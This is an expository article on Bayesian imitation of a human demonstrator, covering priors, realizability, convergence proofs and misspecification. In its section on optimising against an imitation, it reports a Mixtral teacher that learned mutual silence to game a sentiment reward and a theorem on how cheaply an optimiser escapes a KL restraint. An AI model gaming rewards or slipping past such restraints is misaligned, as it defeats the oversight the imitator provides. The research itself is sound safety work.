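# Realizability and pseudorealizability in Bayesian imitation of a human brain

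## What is Bayesian imitation, and why does it matter what the prior contains?

Bayesian imitation is a way for a machine to learn to act like a particular person. The machine, called the *imitator*, observes what the person, called the *demonstrator*, does in a series of situations. Before each action, the imitator computes a probability for everything the demonstrator might do next. It gets these probabilities from a set of candidate rules for how the demonstrator behaves. Each rule has a weight that rises when the rule predicts well and falls when it predicts badly. Once the predictions are good, the imitator can act in the demonstrator's place by sampling its actions from the predicted probabilities.

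AI safety researchers care about Bayesian imitation because a machine that accurately imitates a trusted person should do little that the person wouldn't do. The imitator's predictions provably approach the demonstrator's true probabilities if the true rule is among the imitator's candidates from the start, with a weight above zero. When the demonstrator is a human, the true rule is whatever the person's brain computes. It isn't obvious that a learner of any practical size could include such a rule among its candidates, or that including it would help much if its starting weight were tiny.

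### Hypotheses, weights and one update by hand

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a very general formal version of the set-up. At each step, either the demonstrator or the imitator picks an action, and the environment returns an observation. The history records all actions and observations, including who picked each action. A *hypothesis* is a rule that takes any history and gives a probability to each possible next action. Because it may use the whole history, a hypothesis can describe a person who learns, gets tired or changes her mind. The environment never restarts, so the learner's mistakes can be permanent. But the learner only has to learn how the demonstrator responds to the environment, which should be a much smaller job than modelling the environment itself.

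Each hypothesis $\pi$ has a *prior weight* $w(\pi)$, the probability it has before any data. The weights are positive and add up to one. The weight after some data is the *posterior*, and the imitator's prediction is the *mixture*, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their current probabilities. (Cohen and colleagues have their own imitator act on a more cautious rule than this average, but it computes the weights in the same way.)

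Their toy example is about a woman at a high-end travel agency who picks restaurants for fussy clients. For each request she answers four yes-or-no questions, one of them being whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She goes by intuition, and since clients like variety the same client gets different answers on different nights. The full example has about half a million hypotheses. With one client and one question it shrinks to three: she answers yes with probability 1/3, with probability 2/3, or always. Suppose the prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The mixture's probability for a yes is then

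$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac{7}{12}.$$

She answers yes. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to yes, then divides by the sum of these products, 7/12, so that the weights again add up to one. The next night she answers no, and the weights are updated in the same way.

| Hypothesis | Probability of yes | Prior weight | After "yes" | After "yes, no" |
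|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 0 |
| Mixture's probability of yes | | 7/12 | 5/7 | 4/9 |

A single "no" eliminates C permanently, because C gave that answer probability zero. A and B give both answers some probability, so no answer can eliminate either of them, and evidence can only shift weight from one to the other. This is why a learner facing a demonstrator with some randomness needs weights and can't just cross off refuted candidates.

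In general form, Cohen and colleagues write the posterior as

$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\;q_k=1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $q_k=1$ marks the steps at which the demonstrator picked the action. Steps at which the imitator acted for itself drop out of the product, as they are no evidence about the person.

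Two quantities measure how good the predictions are. *Log-loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the action that occurred. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a predictor that gave the action probability 1/2 loses one bit. Over the two nights the mixture loses about 2.6 bits, while hypothesis B would have lost about 2.2. If B is true, the imitator lost the additional 0.4 bits or so because it didn't know that.

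*KL divergence* is the expected value of that extra cost. For a true distribution $P$ and a predictor $Q$,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is zero only when the two agree, and infinite when $Q$ gives probability zero to something that can happen, as C does. With B as the truth, the mixture's divergence is about 0.02 bits on the first night and about 0.14 bits after the two answers. The prediction gets worse even though the weight on the true hypothesis rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the same evidence eliminates C, whose error had been offsetting A's. This can happen with small samples, since the convergence theorems concern the total divergence over a long run and don't guarantee improvement at every step.

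### Weighting hypotheses by length

In the restaurant example, someone can write down the hypotheses and choose their weights, but nobody can do that for people in general. The learner also can't stay neutral by treating every possible sequence of actions as equally likely, because past actions would then carry no information about later ones. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from this old puzzle about induction and gives the standard solution, which is to use computer programs as the hypotheses and give more weight to the shorter ones.

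The *description complexity* of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity $L$ a weight of about $2^{-L}$, which is the probability of producing a particular $L$-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no valid program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one, so they can be rescaled into probabilities. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs twenty more bits than another starts out about a million times less likely.

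The *Technical Introduction* uses a variant. It weights a hypothesis by the total probability that random code produces it, so a rule that many different programs express gets weight from all of them. This makes the proofs neater, but changing the machine can shift the weights by more than a constant factor, as the post acknowledges.

When weights are based on shortest programs, changing the language can shift them only by a limited factor. One general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter. If an interpreter of $c$ bits exists in each direction, complexities in the two languages differ by at most $c$ and weights by a factor of at most $2^c$. That factor does not grow with the data, but it can be very large, and the mathematics does not determine which language is right. For example, a language with built-in commands for neurons and synapses would shorten the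 description of a brain and raise the weight of any hypothesis that models one.

Cohen and colleagues see "no clear desiderata when choosing a language" and don't claim to have solved the problem of where priors come from. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) explains why the language of existing science can't supply a fundamental prior. One could measure length in that language within a settled science, but a new paradigm tends to be clumsy to state in the old language, and much of its appeal is that it supplies a language in which the world is simple. A fundamental prior would need the language that matches nature's real divisions before anyone has discovered it.

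The choice of prior can drastically affect a learner that also plans. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a collection of the mathematician's research notes, points out that for some universal machines, AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with a simplicity prior over all computable worlds, repeats one action forever. Its prior gives so much weight to the possibility that any other action leads to an inescapable hell that it never tries one. An imitator that only predicts is better off because every action the demonstrator takes tests its beliefs.

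### Adding a limit on computation

A prior over all programs is also uncomputable. Schmidhuber (2002) says that a program can list approximations to the universal prior but never calculate it outright, and that this drawback led to priors based on time-bounded versions of description complexity.

Kosoy calls the general type a *bounded simplicity prior*. It favors simpler hypotheses, with weights of roughly $2^{-\text{description complexity}}$, and has a bound on computing resources. The bound can be hard, which excludes hypotheses that need too much computation, or soft, which only reduces their weight, and a prior may combine the two.

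The first example in Cohen and colleagues' paper puts a hard bound on computation time. The hypotheses are all programs that compute a demonstrator's action probabilities in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the length of the history. Each program has a weight proportional to $2^{-\text{program length}}$. The restriction makes their imitator computable, but it still allows very slow programs because the constant of proportionality can be anything. A program that spent an enormous but fixed number of steps on each moment of a simulated brain's life would qualify. A real learner has a fixed amount of computation, so the size of the constant determines which programs it can consider.

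For a soft bound, Kosoy's shortform has a worked-out construction. She devised it to define goal-directed behaviour and used it to weight environments, but it covers rules for acting just as well. A program $P$ runs first and outputs a circuit $R$. The circuit then does the step-by-step work: it reads each new symbol, updates an internal state drawn from a finite set $S$, and produces an output. Kosoy counts five costs and adds them up with a price for each:

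$$C=|P|+\alpha\log(\text{size of }R)+\beta\max(\text{depth of }R,\ \log|S|)+\gamma\log(\text{running time of }P)+\delta\,(\text{memory used by }P).$$

The weight is proportional to $2^{-C}$. For a rule that picks actions, she compares the time to run $P$ to training time, and the time to run $R$ to the time it takes to use the trained system. The two times enter $C$ through their logarithms so that a brute-force search over $n$ bits adds about as much to $C$ as writing those $n$ bits into the program.

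The penalty on time is mild. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the logarithm is in base 2, doubling the size of the circuit adds the same penalty as one more bit of program. The penalty on memory is harsher because it grows linearly with the number of bits that the hypothesis carries from one step to the next, which is $\log|S|$. A hypothesis with $n$ bits of working memory therefore has a penalty of at least $\beta n$. For anything as large as a brain, the penalty on memory could well matter more than the penalty on time.

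### Realizability

*Realizability*, sometimes called a grain of truth, is the condition that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. *Misspecification* means that no hypothesis in the prior is the true one.

The restaurant example can show the difference. Suppose she actually answers yes half the time, so that none of the three hypotheses is correct. The first no rules out C. After that, every no doubles the odds of A against B, and every yes halves them. Since yes and no are equally likely, the odds never settle, and the mixture's predicted probability of yes keeps drifting between stretches near 1/3 and stretches near 2/3, no matter how much data we add.

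The podcast AXRP (2021) presented this as a general problem for the theory of decisions over time, because the exact truth about the environment may lie outside every hypothesis the learner can consider. The episode was about infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel to deal with such cases. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she said that an ordinary Bayesian learner has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior. The technical requirement is absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under the mixture must also have a true probability of zero. Realizability is enough to meet this requirement, because if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight $w$, the mixture gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability.

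The world is far too big to be in any learner's prior, but a single human mind is much smaller. Kosoy suggests in her shortform that with enough computing power, a mind becomes realizable while the world is still far from it. A learner that works well only in the realizable case might then imitate a person, and so acquire reasoning that can handle a world the learner could never have modelled directly. She adds that literally emulating a brain would still take a formidable amount of computation, though a good-enough imitation might be possible sooner.

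### Where the question comes from

Kosoy raised a less hopeful possibility in a discussion about systems trained to imitate human thought. The discussion was in the comments on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) published on the AI Alignment Forum on 19 June, partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Such a system might search and plan only because it copies people who do, or it might have aims of its own and imitate people as a means to them. Christiano thought the language models of the time clearly looked like the first kind, and asked when anyone expected that to change.

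Kosoy replied with a tentative argument. It supposes that the imitator learns roughly as a Bayesian with a bounded simplicity prior, which she believed of transformers, the neural networks behind language models. Exact imitation then usually needs realizability, and the networks of 2022 were too small to contain a brain. As networks grow, they approach a regime she called *pseudorealizability*, in which the brain is in the prior but has very low weight because its description complexity is so high. A sophisticated enough reasoner could partly compensate by inferring features of the brain from the rest of the world, such as its evolutionary history. But a plain model of the whole world with the brain inside it would take too much computation, and would also need *bridge rules*, extra bits that specify which part of the modelled world corresponds to the learner's data. The prior therefore penalises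 the hypothesis that actually models the brain, relative to hypotheses that are themselves goal-directed reasoners, because on Kosoy's theory reasoning at that level can't be fully separated from the pursuit of goals. She expected the change Christiano asked about to come before an AI succeeds at any task as sophisticated as inferring facts about brains from their wider context, and she thought it very believable that the language models of the day had not got that far.

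## Why do the predictions converge when the demonstrator is in the prior?

Kosoy's argument depends on how much prior weight a brain would get, and the convergence theorem shows why the amount matters. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the KL divergence of the imitator's prediction from the demonstrator's true probabilities, summed over all predictions, has an expected value of at most $\ln(1/w)$. Because this total stays finite over infinitely many predictions, the divergence must tend to zero, but a smaller $w$ allows more error along the way.

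### The proof

Write $\mu$ for the true hypothesis, $w$ for its prior weight and $\xi$ for the mixture. The probability that a hypothesis gives to a whole run of actions $a_{1:n}$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to each action in turn. The mixture's probability for the run is the weighted sum of these products:

$$\xi(a_{1:n})=\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\pi(a_{1:n})\;\ge\; w\,\mu(a_{1:n}).$$

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true term alone. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance.

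Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(a_{1:n})}{\xi(a_{1:n})}\le\ln\frac1w .$$

The left side is the mixture's log-loss over the run minus the true hypothesis's log-loss. So on every possible run, the mixture's log-loss exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most $\ln(1/w)$.

The last step is to average over the runs that the demonstrator might produce. The logarithm of a product is a sum with one term per action, and the expected value of each term is the KL divergence at that step. Hence

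$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[D(\mu_t\,\|\,\xi_t)\big]=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{\mu(a_{1:n})}{\xi(a_{1:n})}\right]\le\ln\frac1w ,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ are the two predictions for action $t$. The number of steps $n$ doesn't appear on the right, so the same limit holds for a run that never ends. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, credits this inequality to earlier work going back to Ray Solomonoff in 1978, and derives most of his other results from it.

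By Bayes' rule, the weight of the true hypothesis after the run is $w\,\mu(a_{1:n})/\xi(a_{1:n})$, so the mixture's extra loss is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which that weight has grown. In the restaurant example, with B as the truth, B's weight grew from 1/4 to 1/3, so the mixture lost $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.4$ bits by not knowing that B was true. Since no weight can exceed one, B's weight can grow by a factor of at most four, and the mixture's extra loss can never exceed two bits.

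Loss is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Under a simplicity prior, the true hypothesis has weight $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its description complexity, so the bound is $L\ln 2$ nats, or $L$ bits. The imitator's total expected error is therefore at most the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the demonstrator.

The proof assumes very little about the demonstrator. Many convergence theorems in statistics require independent observations, or behaviour whose statistics stay the same over time. Bayesian prediction over a countable set of hypotheses requires neither, as *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) points out. The environment can respond in any way, because the imitator takes observations as given. The sum then runs over the rounds in which the demonstrator acted.

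The only substantive assumption is that the prior gives the truth positive weight, which is harder to ensure when the truth depends on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a convergence theorem for agents that are part of the world they predict. If such an agent plans with a Bayesian mixture, changing its prior changes how it acts, and therefore changes the truth that the prior must include. The paper constructs special classes of hypotheses that still meet the positive-weight condition. The problem doesn't arise if the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't depend on the imitator's prior.

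### An example with twenty bits

Suppose the true hypothesis about the demonstrator takes 20 bits to specify, so its prior weight is $w=2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Then the expected total divergence is at most $20\ln 2\approx 13.9$ nats.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a number of bad predictions. The *total variation* between two predictions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. For a yes-or-no question it is the gap between the two probabilities of yes. Pinsker's inequality says that a total variation of $\varepsilon$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats. A round on which the imitator is off by 0.1 or more therefore uses up at least 0.02 nats, and the expected number of such rounds is at most

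$$\frac{\ln(1/w)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{13.86}{0.02}\approx 693 .$$

Each additional bit of description complexity adds about 35 rounds to this limit. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the limit by a hundred, to about 69,000 rounds. The limit grows only linearly with complexity, but it would be enormous for a brain.

A much stronger claim holds when the demonstrator is deterministic and the imitator always guesses the action to which it assigns the highest probability. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the correct action a probability of at most 1/2, so the update at least doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight starts at $2^{-20}$, it can double only twenty times before it reaches one, so the imitator makes at most twenty wrong guesses in total. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the general rule that the number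 of errors is on the order of the complexity of the sequence.

If the demonstrator is random, even someone who knew her exact probabilities would guess wrong some of the time. Hutter bounds how many more mistakes the imitator makes than this informed guesser. If the informed guesser is expected to make 1,000 mistakes over some period, the imitator is expected to make at most about 250 more. His result assumes that the guesses don't influence what happens next, which is true of an imitator that only watches but not of one that acts.

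These limits for a random demonstrator apply to averages, and an unlucky run can exceed them. A proof in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses a source that tosses a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that every toss comes up the same way. Suppose the tosses are yes-or-no answers, the rival always predicts yes, and the coin has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, with the rest on the rival. The mixture is nearly certain of a yes on the first round, and its divergence from the truth is about 6.6 nats. Each yes makes the next divergence slightly larger, while the first no eliminates the rival and reduces the divergence to zero for all later rounds. With probability 1/4, the first two answers are both yes, and the total divergence then reaches at least 20.8 nats. The average total over all runs is 13.9 nats, so the general bound can't be improved for this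 case.

### Solomonoff's theorem and the merging of opinions

The best-known convergence theorem uses the universal mixture, a prior that includes every computable hypothesis. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the true probabilities are computable, the mixture's predictions converge to them with probability one, as stated in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*. The finite bound applies because the mixture includes the true hypothesis, whose description complexity determines the bound. Realizability then requires only that some program could compute the demonstrator's probabilities. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* observes that the theorem holds even if an adversary chose the program to make prediction hard.

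Convergence with probability one still allows the predictions to fail to converge on some runs, provided their combined probability is zero. *Universal Convergence* constructs a version of the universal mixture whose predictions never converge on a particular run, even though that run passes every computable test of randomness. A demonstrator would produce such a run with probability zero, so this matters little in practice for imitation.

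David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a different kind of theorem in 1962. Let $P$ be the true distribution over everything the demonstrator will do, and $Q$ the learner's. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which realizability guarantees: $Q$ must not rule out anything that has positive probability under $P$. In the form that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives, the conclusion is that

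$$\sup_E\big|P(E\mid a_{1:t})-Q(E\mid a_{1:t})\big|\to 0\quad\text{with }P\text{-probability one},$$

where $E$ ranges over all events in the future.

Such an event can concern the whole future, for example "she will never again choose a restaurant with a Michelin star". The finite bound covers only the next action at each step. Vovk (2007) draws the same distinction in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*. Suppose the learner in the restaurant example spreads its prior evenly over all probabilities of yes between zero and one, and the true probability is exactly 1/2. No single value has positive weight, so the finite bound does not apply. The *Philosophical Treatise* explains that for smooth families like this, the total error grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, slowly enough for the next-answer predictions to become accurate almost all the time. But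 the event that the long-run share of yeses is exactly 1/2 has true probability one, and the learner gives it probability zero forever. Merging fails here because absolute continuity fails, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging essentially requires that condition.

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem covers predictions further into the future but gives no rate of convergence, so it yields no number comparable to 693. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2020 result about a learner with Solomonoff's prior, whose confidence in a statement like "all future rewards will be non-negative" can rise more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future typically rises much sooner. The guarantee is weakest for the question of whether an imitator will *ever* do something terrible, because that question is about the whole future.

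### What "exact" imitation means

In all of these theorems, the probabilities converge, not the individual answers. If the travel agent says yes at random with probability 2/3, a perfect imitator does too. Their answers on any given night will still differ with probability 4/9, because each chooses independently.

The posterior also doesn't have to single out the true hypothesis. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities on every history that occurs, Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights. So if another hypothesis matches the true one in this way and started with equal weight, the true one's weight can never rise above 1/2. This doesn't harm the predictions, and it lowers the limit on the mixture's extra loss by one bit. But we can't tell from accurate predictions how the heaviest hypotheses produce them. A detailed model of the agent's brain and a completely different program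 could share the weight indefinitely if they made the same predictions about restaurants.

The learner doesn't have to average over hypotheses either. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* proves that if the true hypothesis is in the countable set, a learner can predict with whichever single hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, and its predictions for the whole future will still converge. The proof is considerably harder than the Bayesian one.

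### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose a rival hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one for a million rounds and then diverges. Until then, no evidence can shift weight between them. If the rival's prior weight was a thousand times that of the true hypothesis, the mixture will follow the rival into error when the two diverge, and nothing in the imitator's earlier record would warn of it.

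After any amount of data, the expected divergence still to come is at most $\ln(1/w')$, where $w'$ is the true hypothesis's current weight. This follows from repeating the same proof with the posterior as the prior. Calculating this bound requires knowing which hypothesis is true. The theorem also counts all rounds equally, so an error when the stakes are high uses up no more of the total than an error of the same size when they are low.

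The bound also does not cover histories that never occur. If no client ever asks the agent to plan a funeral, hypotheses that differ only about funerals keep the relative weights the prior gave them. This matters once the imitator starts acting, because its actions can lead to situations in which nobody has watched the demonstrator.

Even on familiar histories, the imitator can badly overestimate how often the demonstrator does something rare. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. The true one gives a certain action probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$ at step $t$, and the other gives it probability $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. If the action never occurs, the gap between the mixture's probability and the true one shrinks to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but their ratio grows in proportion to $t$. If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, by step 1,000 the mixture gives the action several hundred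 times its true probability. Both probabilities are tiny by then, so an imitator that samples its actions will hardly ever take this one. But the overestimate could matter in a system that searches for such actions.

### Optimising against an imitation

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The convergence theorem makes $D(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, so the imitator gives adequate probability to whatever the demonstrator does. The reverse, $D(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$, penalises the imitator for doing things the demonstrator wouldn't. Suppose the demonstrator never cancels a client's booking, and the imitator gives that action a probability of 1/1,000 but is otherwise as accurate as it can be. The first divergence is about 0.001 nats and the second is infinite.

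*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studied the use of an imitator to restrain a system that pursues reward. Developers of language models commonly do something similar. They train a model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on $D(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{predictive model})$, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the predictive model were the trusted demonstrator herself, the penalty for taking an action she never takes would be infinite. An imitation of her doesn't provide that protection. Suppose she never takes some action, but the imitator and the new policy both take it with the same small probability. Her divergence from the imitator is then tiny, and the new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, but the new policy's divergence from her is infinite.

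Their main theorem says how cheaply a reward-seeking policy can break away from the demonstrator's behaviour. It assumes Solomonoff's prior and an event $E$ that has never happened before. When $E$ happens, for any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy with expected value above $v$ whose divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is less than

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

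Here $K$ is description complexity, $U$ is the utility function that the policy maximises, $v\,\xi$ is the target value times the probability the mixture assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof uses dominance again, this time in favour of the wrong policy. Any hypothesis about the demonstrator has a twin that copies it until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The twin needs only $\Delta$ bits of additional code, for $E$, the utility function $U$ and the target $v$, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data can't change the ratio of their weights. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture therefore predicts that the demonstrator will start maximising $U$, and a policy that does so has a divergence of at most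 $\Delta$ bits from the imitator.

If $\Delta$ is 30, the imitator assigns this behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion. That may be an acceptable risk if the imitator just samples its actions. But an optimiser allowed 30 bits of divergence from the imitator can adopt the behaviour with certainty.

More data barely helps, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It increases this slowly because reaching a particular round is itself a new event, and the numbers of some very late rounds have very short descriptions. Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an optimiser under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the base policy copies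 the demonstrator perfectly.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a copy of it to play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The original model played the student and also served as the base policy. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the base policy to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so mutual silence scored well. The teacher used much of its allowed divergence to start this pattern, and continuing it added very little. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version 85% of the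 time.

Roughly speaking, a policy within 10 nats of the true source of the data would behave in a way that the source does at least once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent while a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you". They concluded that the trained policy was probably further from the human data than from the model of it. This is good evidence that an optimiser can exploit a predictor's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the theorem as a whole, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian learner. The researchers also acknowledge that silence wasn't simple *because* it was optimal, so the experiment didn't test their claim that policies near the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions.

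In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to the goal of staying close to human behaviour. The commenter argued that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it, so judgements of reward may extend further than examples of behaviour. Another doubted this, arguing that anyone able to extrapolate past rewards to a new situation could probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The paper concedes that its approach limits what a superhuman system could achieve. It recommends regularising to a more cautious imitator that asks for help when uncertain, though nobody yet has a practical way to build one.

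Ebtekar and Cohen have since proposed an agent that responds to novelty in the opposite way. They measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at that point. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The optimiser in the 2024 paper exploits the uncertainty that follows a simple new event, but the same uncertainty makes this agent hold back. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls too low, and also at random, with decreasing frequency. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. The agent doesn't use an imitation of the mentor, but its prior must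 give positive weight to the true environment, which is much more to include than one person.

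## What happens when the demonstrator is not in the prior?

The bound of $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite when $w$ is zero, so the convergence theorem gives no guarantee for a demonstrator outside the prior. The predictions sometimes still settle on a decent approximation and sometimes never settle. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, illustrates both outcomes with coins.

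### Two coins with a pattern

A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias, that its flips are independent, and that all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the learner's probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin really has a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias.

Suppose instead that the flips strictly alternate, starting with tails. The learner's probability for heads is exactly 1/2 after every even number of flips, and 50/101 after 99 flips. A probability near 1/2 is the best it can do, because no fixed bias can represent alternation. A person would spot the pattern within a few flips, but the learner keeps losing about one bit per flip forever.

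Now suppose the coin comes up in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Tails so far | Learner's probability of the same side again | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 | 64 heads |
| 64 heads | 85 | 42 | 86/129 ≈ 0.67 | 128 tails |

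At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. It favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of each run and becomes fairly confident of the right side only as the run ends. Each bad stretch lasts about twice as long as the one before. A person who changed her habits at longer and longer intervals would have the same effect on an imitator that assumed her habits were fixed.

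### Independent data and the closest hypothesis

If the demonstrator's answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities, the posterior usually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk published a result of this kind in 1966. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves one that covers very large sets of hypotheses and describes how fast the posterior concentrates.

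The restaurant example shows why this happens. When the travel agent said yes half the time, the odds between A (1/3) and B (2/3) never settled. If she instead says yes with probability 0.4, each no still doubles A's odds and each yes halves them, but 60% of her answers are now no, so A gains an average of 0.2 bits a night on B. This equals B's divergence from the truth, 0.214 bits, minus A's, 0.014 bits. After 100 nights, A's odds have typically grown by a factor of about a million. The imitator becomes nearly certain of A and keeps predicting yes with probability 1/3.

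But A is false, and no amount of data will correct it. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification generally doesn't. The stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable when the model is wrong, so a confident posterior is not evidence that the truth was in the prior.

The hypothesis closest in KL divergence can also be an odd choice, because log-loss grows without limit as the probability given to an actual event approaches zero. Jewson points out that removing a single outlier can greatly change the conclusions. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that models a person very well but gives probability zero to a slip of the pen would lose all its weight the first time she made one.

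Even with independent data, the usual condition on the prior isn't always enough to make the posterior concentrate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

A bigger difficulty for imitation is that people's actions aren't independent draws, because people learn and react to what has just happened. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy mentioned that some guarantees extend to ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stationary distribution. She considered this a very strong assumption that realistic environments don't meet. The coin with doubling runs doesn't meet it either.

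### A bound for any demonstrator

A weaker guarantee needs no such assumptions. The proof of the convergence theorem started from the fact that the mixture gives any run of actions at least $w$ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The same holds for every hypothesis $\nu$ in the prior, true or false. So even if the demonstrator's true rule $\mu$ is not in the prior,

$$\ln\frac{\mu(a_{1:n})}{\xi(a_{1:n})}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}+\ln\frac{\mu(a_{1:n})}{\nu(a_{1:n})}.$$

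Averaging over runs, as in that proof, turns both logarithms of ratios into total KL divergences. Because the result holds for every $\nu$, it holds for whichever one makes the right side smallest:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[D(\mu_t\,\|\,\xi_t)\big]\;\le\;\min_\nu\left\{\ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[D(\mu_t\,\|\,\nu_t)\big]\right\}.$$

If the truth is in the prior, choosing $\nu=\mu$ makes the second term zero and recovers the old bound. Otherwise, the imitator's total divergence is at most the number of bits needed to identify an approximation in the prior plus the approximation's own divergence from the truth. For the agent who says yes 40% of the time, identifying hypothesis A takes one bit and its divergence adds 0.014 bits a night, so over 1,000 nights the imitator's total divergence is at most about 15 bits.

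The best approximation depends on how long the imitator has been learning. Suppose a crude model of a person takes 20 bits to specify and has a divergence of 0.1 bits per action, while a detailed one takes 1,020 bits and has 0.01 bits per action. After 1,000 actions, the crude model limits the total to 120 bits and the detailed one to 1,030. After 100,000 actions, the limits are 10,020 and 2,020. The detailed model gives the lower limit beyond about 11,000 actions.

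The bound also shows that the predictions can converge without exact realizability. If some hypothesis in the prior improves fast enough to keep its total divergence finite, the mixture's total divergence stays finite too. If every hypothesis has a permanent error, the bound's first term still becomes negligible when we divide by $n$, so the imitator's long-run average divergence is no worse than that of the best hypothesis.

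The doubling runs show that a learner can do almost as well as the best coin in its prior and still predict badly, with predictions that never settle. Over the first 255 flips, the learner loses about 238 bits, compared with about 234 for the best fixed bias in hindsight and none for a learner that knew the pattern.

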